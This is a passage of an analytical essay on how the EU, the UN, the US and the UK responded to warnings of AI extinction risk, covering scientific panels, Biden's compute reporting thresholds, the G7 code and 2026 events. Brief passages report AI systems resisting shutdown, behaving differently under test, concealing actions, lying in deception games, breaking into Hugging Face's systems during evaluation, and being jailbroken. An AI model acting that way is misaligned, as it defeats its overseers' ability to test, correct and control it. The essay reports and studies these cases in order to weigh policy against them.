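Her other measures did not fill the gap either. Supercomputer time for start-ups may be sensible industrial policy, but it helps more companies train models without making them safer. Early compliance would only bring forward the requirements of the same Act. Only the expert panel bore directly on the warning, because its members could at least work out how seriously to take it. A politician who isn't sure whether a danger is real can reasonably ask scientists first. But she had just said that time was short,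 and she gave the panel no budget, timetable or powers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Daniela Tafani, an Italian philosopher, called the passage a textbook case of regulatory capture in *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post on the mailing list of the Nexa research centre in Turin. She quoted the passage but gave no argument for the charge. Presumably she shared the suspicion that the licensing proposals had raised in Washington. Heads of leading laboratories had signed the statement and stood to gain from strict rules, and the Commission president was now repeating their words to justify policy.

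The companies had access to the Commission. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, and that Sundar Pichai of Google met three commissioners in a single day. Yet industry associations criticised von der Leyen's speech. DIGITALEUROPE's *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023) complained of her "pessimistic portrayal of AI". Oliver Süme (2023), chair of the German internet industry association eco, said she had focused too much on the dangers. This counts against the idea that the industry as a whole had captured her, though a few leading laboratories may want things that the rest of the industry does not.

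Von der Leyen had credited the warning to "developers, academics and experts", and many of the signatories were academics, including Bengio and Russell, which makes it hard to dismiss the statement as marketing. Their involvement doesn't fully answer the charge of capture, which is about who gains from the resulting policy, but the policy itself mostly counts against the charge. She had promised the law four years earlier, and the supercomputers were for start-ups rather than the big laboratories. Her plan to give technology companies seats on a panel that would judge the risks of their own products was the part most open to that charge.

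Her critics had a better case in 2025, when she said the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year instead of around 2050. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL requested the basis for this forecast under freedom of information rules. The National (2025) reported that the sources the Commission provided included statements by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

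### How the climate panel works, and whether it suits AI

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists read published research, judge how strong the evidence is and report to governments. The IPCC does no research of its own and has no regulatory role. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments can negotiate the wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown the science in it, though it does not have to act on it.

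An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and reports have become harder to approve as climate change has become more politicised. A cycle that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 would end in 2029 or 2030. The IPCC is slow and leaves the response to others, whereas von der Leyen said her panel would allow "a fast and globally coordinated response".

A scientific panel can solve the problem of speed by publishing shorter reports more often. Access to data is a harder problem. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but scientists need the developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to a preliminary report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The report adds that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see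 only the results that developers choose to share. Even with full access, scientists might get misleading results, because some models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions, but it may be too late by the time they have it. Climate scientists face a version of this problem, but AI, unlike the climate, changes several times while scientists are writing an assessment of it.

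Offering companies seats on the panel, as von der Leyen suggested, might make them more forthcoming, but it would also make the panel somewhat less independent. Companies still wouldn't have to hand over test results unless a law required it. A scientific panel is therefore likely to be much more useful alongside rules that force companies to disclose what they know than as a substitute for them.

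### The International AI Safety Report

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, proposed his own global panel on 26 October 2023. Its experts would be nominated by the countries and organisations attending his AI summit the following week, and would report on the state of AI science. The governments at the summit commissioned the report, now called the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio became its chair.

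The latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had full discretion over the content. This is the main difference from the IPCC, where governments approve the summaries, and it probably helped the second edition appear little more than two years after the summit.

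Bengio and his co-authors covered only the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than von der Leyen had proposed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they concluded that safety practices were not keeping up with what the models could do. Like the IPCC's scientists, they left the choice of remedy to governments. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* notes that they made no specific policy recommendations.

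### The United Nations panel

The UN took longer but created something closer to von der Leyen's proposal. In October 2023 it formed an advisory body, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the following September. The body's first recommendation was a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

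The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate of Cyprus, speaking for the EU, welcomed the panel and urged its members to protect their independence. Britain's delegate asked them to publish their working procedures. The idea had reached the UN, as von der Leyen had hoped in New Delhi, but without the support of the United States, whose institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Two Americans still sit on the panel, since members serve in a personal capacity.

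Governments had argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted a channel to guide it, and richer countries refused. Most governments agreed that big technology companies should have no undue influence, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the panel's members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

Bengio also chairs this panel, together with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers much more than catastrophe, including jobs, child safety and a machine translation error that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. On loss of control, the panel wrote that reliable methods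 for controlling highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. On biological weapons, its members thought AI was lowering the expertise an attacker needs but could not say how large the danger was. The General Assembly had excluded military AI from the panel's remit. Von der Leyen had pointed out in 2023 that AI had both military and civilian uses.

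Eryk Salvaggio objected that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he argued that governments that rely on the report will also overlook who is accountable. He praised one sentence, in which the panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The panel produced its next publication quickly. After AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the panel issued an assessment on 21 September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was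 that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

A few months is much faster than six years, but the panel released the assessment as an advance unedited version, and the Council on Foreign Relations had warned in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Like the proposal made in Strasbourg, the panel in New York has also faced suspicion about industry influence. Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

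At the G7 summit in June 2026, von der Leyen called for independent bodies to evaluate new models before companies release them, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. This proposal moved her closer to a remedy that fits the danger she had quoted. Days before the summit, Anthropic had shut down two of its models for all customers in response to a US government order.

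## President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. For the first time, the US government required companies building the most capable AI models to report what they were doing. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text of the order, takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with about one page devoted to the reporting duties.

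When Biden explained the order's purpose, he listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. He did not mention extinction, but the dangers that worried the scientists appear in the order's definitions.

### Dual-use foundation models

Biden aimed the reporting duties at what he called *dual-use foundation models*. These are models that learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they become good at them. The order has three examples:

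- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two examples are forms of misuse and the third is loss of control, so the definition covers both routes to catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues had described. The third example is loosely worded, though, and could mean either a model that deceives its own operators or one that helps a person deceive an inspector.

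A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. This was sensible, because users keep finding ways around such refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until someone has built and tested it. A company planning a training run could not tell from the definition whether it had to report. Biden therefore added numerical triggers, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose better ones.

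### What companies had to report

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to do so. Each company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to say who owned and held the model weights and how it guarded the weights against theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and what it had done to make the model safer.

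The order gave NIST, the federal standards institute, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, with help from the new US AI Safety Institute. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not yet require them to run such tests, but the leading laboratories had promised the White House in July that they would test for much the same dangers.

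Separately, anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whatever its intended use.

Three interim triggers decided who was covered:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second when training AI.

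The thresholds counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid them by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Biden gave no reasons for the numbers chosen. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots and their training data is much more directly relevant to causing biological harm.

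A cluster just big enough to report, running at its full 10²⁰ operations per second, would take about 11.6 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that trigger reporting for a general model. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of capacity, the cluster would reach the general model trigger in about 29 days and the biological trigger in about 42 minutes.

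A company with a cluster half the threshold size would not have had to report the cluster. It could still have used 10²⁶ operations to train a model in about 58 days, and would then have had to report the model. In 2023, a cluster at the threshold would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training.

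Probably no model released in 2023 crossed the general threshold. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. OpenAI has never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. The EU later set its own threshold at 10²⁵. As late as September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote in a proposed rule that the US threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" (Federal Register, 2024).

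Biden evidently aimed section 4.2 at the next generation of models, much as the White House had done with the July commitments. That suited people who feared GPT-4's successors but offered very little to those who thought GPT-4 itself needed watching.

### A survey of the defence industry

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry for the national defence. Among other things, the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and study whether American industry can supply what the national defence needs.

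It takes several steps to get from there to a chatbot's red-team results. The Commerce Department set them out in its 2024 proposal:

1. Makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals.
2. The government therefore needs to know which companies are building such models, and whether it should encourage them to build more.
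3. An unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military equipment, and an enemy could sabotage an insecure one, so the government also needs to see safety tests and security plans.
4. Adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and the government has to know about dangerous capabilities in order to prepare.

Only the last step has much to do with the scientists' warnings about extinction, and the main American response to those warnings was, on paper, a survey of the defence industry. In its announcement of the proposal, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security likewise treated reliability, resistance to cyberattack and misuse by adversaries as matters of national defence and American technological leadership.

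The argument is a little strained, but it was probably enough to justify demanding information, which Congress had given the president the power to do. It would not have justified a licence, because no statute allowed the president to forbid a company to train or release a model. Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote of a later order by President Trump that, without plausible statutory backing, courts would quickly block any compulsory permit for new models. American courts now also expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of great economic importance, and in 2024 they stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of an unclear law. A licence to publish software might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

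So a company that crossed the 10²⁶ line had to tell the government, and could then carry on.

### Foreign customers, civil rights and the government's own AI

The order also covered foreign developers who rent computing clusters instead of owning them. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report and identify any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, check their clients' identities, and keep records of their names, payment details and internet addresses. The legal basis was a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

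The interim trigger for these reports was narrower than the one for American developers. A foreign customer's model counted only if it both needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Training the same model more slowly on a smaller cluster would not have triggered a report.

Some of the order's other measures against catastrophe relied on money or persuasion. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Biden could not compel them to check, so he told federal agencies that fund biology to require their grantees to buy from companies that do. He also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to regulate the training and release of models that could. The senators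 had been ready to legislate on open models, but Biden asked for a public consultation and a report.

Most of the remaining pages deal with the kinds of harm that critics of the extinction statement had wanted governments to put first. The Attorney General was to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers and make clear that those who use AI to monitor employees' work must still pay them for all their hours. Each large federal agency was to appoint a chief AI officer. When an agency used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety, it would have to follow minimum practices, such as checking for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. Biden also discouraged agencies from banning chatbots outright.

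Biden could go further with federal agencies than with the laboratories, because a president can give agencies direct orders. The order therefore did much more about federal hiring tools and benefits software than about the models that had prompted the warnings. It also suggests that the two camps of 2023 were not really competing for space, since its 36 pages addressed the concerns of both.

### Was it too much, or too little?

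The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it hindered innovation. In June 2026, Trump boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers.

This is a weak complaint about the reporting duties themselves. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time, which is negligible for a company that can pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The complaint is stronger as a worry about further regulation. Officials who receive reports of dangerous capabilities will want to act on them, and Biden had already asked one department to recommend further rules.

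People with quite different views of regulation criticised the choice of compute as a trigger. Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which favours stronger oversight, acknowledges that compute is convenient to measure but calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk".

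A developer can plan a training run to use just under the threshold amount of compute. Training methods also improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed halved annually, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, an eighth of the threshold, and nobody would have to report it. A developer can also make a finished model much more capable through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or training it to reason step by step, all of which may use little compute compared with the original run.

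Defenders of the threshold can reasonably answer the first two points by noting that Biden told the Commerce Department to update it regularly. A trigger for reports also doesn't have to be very accurate, because a company with a harmless model that meets it just fills in some forms. The third point is harder to answer. The department's 2024 proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations per training run, and a small run that made someone else's model dangerous would have fallen below that.

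A threshold that is too high does more damage than one that is too low, because the government never learns about dangerous models that fall below it. The biological trigger shows that the drafters knew compute meant different things for different models, but the order made no similar correction for, say, a modest model trained specifically to break into computers. Tech Policy Press would keep some kind of compute threshold but add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for major changes after training, and incident reports. Regulators seem to need both compute thresholds and testing, since they can use compute to decide which models to examine before training begins but can only find out what those models can do by testing them.

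The people who took the warnings most seriously objected that Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release, even if a company reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Bengio, Altman and the two senators had all asked for licensing, which the order did not require.

In the order's defense, Biden had nothing else to offer without Congress, and the reporting requirements were worth having. In 2023 officials did not know which companies were training which models, how well the companies protected their model weights, or what their internal tests had found. With that information, an administration could have pressed a company privately or taken evidence to Congress. Both would have been slow, and the second would have required a Congress willing to act. The order was close to useless for stopping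 dangerous AI development quickly, but it was a reasonable start at informing the government, provided that somebody kept it going.

### The 2024 rule and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In July the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) said that agencies had completed on schedule all the tasks due within 270 days. At the same time, Apple became the sixteenth company to join the voluntary commitments.

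On 11 September 2024 the department proposed to turn the single survey into a permanent system. Every quarter, companies would report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the next six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security would send each company questions to answer within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The department kept the 10²⁶ figure, moved biological models to a separate survey, and dropped the condition that a cluster's machines must all be in one data centre. Under that condition, a company could have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two data centres.

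The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, along with many of Biden's other actions, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In a further order, number 14179, he directed his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

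The duty to report lasted less than fifteen months. It covered hardly any finished models for most of that time, and it ended as companies were approaching the model size it was written for. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so another president could send the survey again.

### Washington returns to the subject in 2026

Trump's administration returned to the subject of advanced AI through cybersecurity. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and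 to work with officials to select those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a compulsory licence.

In some ways this went further than Biden's order. Officials would examine the model itself instead of reading a company's account of it, and they would judge it by what it could do. But Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control, and it made reporting compulsory. Under the order, a company could work out for itself whether it had passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it can't do with a classified test, though it may ask the government for a ruling.

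The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government withdrew the restrictions almost three weeks later, once Anthropic promised to add further protections.

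Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that this applies to a chatbot, because a user has at most potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access is not a release. The Commerce Department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

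Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and the government acted without any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Transformer could not easily tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. In its view, an administration that had long opposed licensing had created the worst version of it. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the administration might regulate AI in the same way in future.

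Biden's order published its thresholds but gave the government no means of stopping anything. In June 2026 the government did take a model it considered dangerous off the market, and it also obtained extra safeguards. But outsiders could not check its reason, and other companies could not learn from the case what to avoid.

OpenAI soon came under the same pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted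 that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it kept companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced the White House Accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the announcement the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

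The companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will implement internal controls. The controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews, though the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold them by then.

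This improves on the promises of July 2023, which included no outside auditor. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and because the deadlines are only promises, a company that misses one will not have broken the law.

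## The London speeches, the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code

On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said at the Royal Society in London that humanity might one day lose control of AI. He was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. He wanted the countries there to agree on what the dangers were, but he did not want a new law.

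### Sunak's reasons for waiting

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned first of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" people could lose control of AI completely, and read out the extinction statement, as Ursula von der Leyen had done in Strasbourg six weeks earlier. He told the public not to lose sleep over this, since some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had to act, because the consequences would be very serious and many of the technology's biggest developers had warned of them.

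Rishi Sunak was concerned that only the companies building AI were testing its safety. He said they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and were competing to build the best ones fastest. He argued that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework", but he did not announce compulsory tests and said that the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

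Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate AI. The first was a presumption in favour of innovation, which would apply even if everybody understood AI perfectly. The second was that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand. The second reason gets weaker as understanding improves, and Sunak proposed to improve that understanding. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce of AI researchers inside the government, and he now announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models.

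The argument that governments need to understand AI before regulating it has some merit. The European Commission drafted its AI Act before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no good place for foundation models. But a government can make companies report accidents and test results without knowing how their models work, and those reports would help it understand them. Sunak relied instead on access that the companies had granted voluntarily and could withdraw without breaking any law.

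Several academics made stronger versions of this complaint on the day of the speech, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak had ignored years of research on how AI works and whom it harms. He also thought laws should come first, setting out what a society will accept, and that engineers should then comply. European legislators wrote rules for automated data processing in 1995, and discrimination law applies to every technology. In his view, a government that waits lets companies decide what is possible and then tries to limit the damage. The philosopher Carissa Véliz cited *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry, as proof that no industry can regulate itself.

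Mittelstadt's examples apply better to discrimination than to loss of control. A legislator can forbid a bank to discriminate without knowing how its software works, because courts know roughly what discrimination looks like. In 2023 nobody knew which test result would show that a very capable model was safely under control. Sunak's argument was stronger on loss of control, but while it supports setting up an institute, it gives little reason to avoid disclosure rules.

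Others at Oxford doubted the extreme risks themselves. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, said extrapolation often gives results no better than random, and that researchers would learn more from the misbehaviour of robotaxis in San Francisco. He said he would consider regulation if the taxi companies refused to share their data. Matthias Holweg of the business school called the existential fears misplaced. He also thought British rules hardly mattered, because firms would follow a single global standard and expected it to be the EU's.

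### The risk papers

The government published three papers on AI risk with the speech. The main one, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, described much the same two ways of losing control as Bengio and colleagues had that week. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI and then find it too hard to take them back, or AI systems might actively work to gain influence.

For the second, a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user who gives the system a goal such as self-preservation, or from goals that its developers never intended. The officials found early signs of the ability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and in a later survey they agreed with its opinion considerably more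 often. Some models could maintain a consistent lie in simple games of deception. No system in 2023 could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, although some could do parts of this. To cause a catastrophe, such systems would also need some control over, say, weapons or financial markets, which people could give them or they could seize. The officials called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

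The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for a longer-range paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Their guesses for when artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never, and the office noted that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in it. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. Many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and prevent anyone from switching it off.

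The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and looked about 18 months ahead. The analysts expected AI to make existing threats faster and larger, above all hacking and fraud, more than to create new ones. Terrorists would still have to get hold of physical materials. On the paper's scale, "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20%. If the experts in the longer-range paper had meant the phrase that way, no government would tolerate the danger they described from a power station. They probably meant it more loosely, which is a good reason to ask experts for numbers.

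### A voluntary code from the G7

On 30 October, the day of Biden's order, the leaders of the G7 published a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Japan, which held the presidency that year, had led the negotiations, known as the Hiroshima Process. The United States and the EU both endorsed the code, so it is one of the few texts from late 2023 that set out what both wanted from developers.

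The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 11 actions. Many repeat promises companies had made to the White House in July, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The G7 added written policies for managing risk, work on international technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and copyright.

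Under the first action in the G7 code, which deals with catastrophe, developers should test a model at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should check whether it could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build, help with hacking, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. They should also look for bias, disinformation and chain reactions that might affect a whole city. The list doesn't include deceiving human overseers, which Biden put into his definition of dual-use models the same day.

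Under the code, organisations should also not develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would rule out some models. But the G7 didn't define "substantial", so each company has to judge its own risks, and a company that judges them badly faces no penalty.

This vagueness is probably why the United States and the EU could both accept the code. The G7 described it as guidance for use while governments worked on more lasting rules, and let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. American officials could treat it as an international version of the July promises, and European officials could treat it as a stopgap until the AI Act. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders on the Hiroshima* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to the code. The drafters had also promised to develop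 ways of monitoring whether companies kept to it. In February 2025, the OECD opened a public reporting system for this, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their own practices.

### Harris and the "full spectrum" of risk

US vice president Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the summit's first day. According to the White House transcript, she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and she agreed that they demanded global action.

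Then she turned to harms that were already happening. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. After each one she asked whether the harm was not existential for that person, and she also asked whether disinformation was not existential for democracy. She concluded that "AI safety" had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

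Harris used "existential" both for threats to human survival, as in the scientists' warnings, and for harms that ruin one person's life, as in her examples. She didn't need the wordplay, because a government should free an innocent man from prison whether or not his case is called existential.

Her spectrum also left out loss of control, which Sunak had named six days earlier and which Biden's order covered. Both of the threats to humanity she named involve people misusing AI.

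However, she went further than Sunak on regulation. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and asked for legislation, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies. She also announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and that ten foundations had committed $200 million to AI in the public interest.

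Reviewers interpreted the speech in opposite ways. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, published in *The Spectator*, Colwell complained that Harris had obscured the danger by focusing on civil rights. Humans were already wrongly imprisoning people and cancelling their health plans, he wrote, while badly programmed AI "might kill all of us". The Center for Data Innovation was surprised that she had endorsed the idea of existential risk so bluntly, without noting, as Sunak had, that some experts thought it would never happen.

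Colwell's first point is weak, because software can repeat one bad decision across thousands of cases. A better reply to Harris is that faulty benefit decisions and extinction require different policy tools. Someone who loses a health plan can appeal, a court can restore the plan, and an auditor can count how often the software makes mistakes. Because such mistakes are common, regulators can learn from them and tighten the rules. None of this works for an engineered pandemic. Governments would have to prevent it, probably by testing a few models before release, protecting their weights from theft and cooperating with other countries that have similar models.

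Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a more general version of this point in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He came away from the summit's first day thinking that AI's risks were largely separate problems, so different that there is "no single such thing as AI safety". His concern was hype rather than Harris, whose handling of the subject he preferred to Sunak's. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

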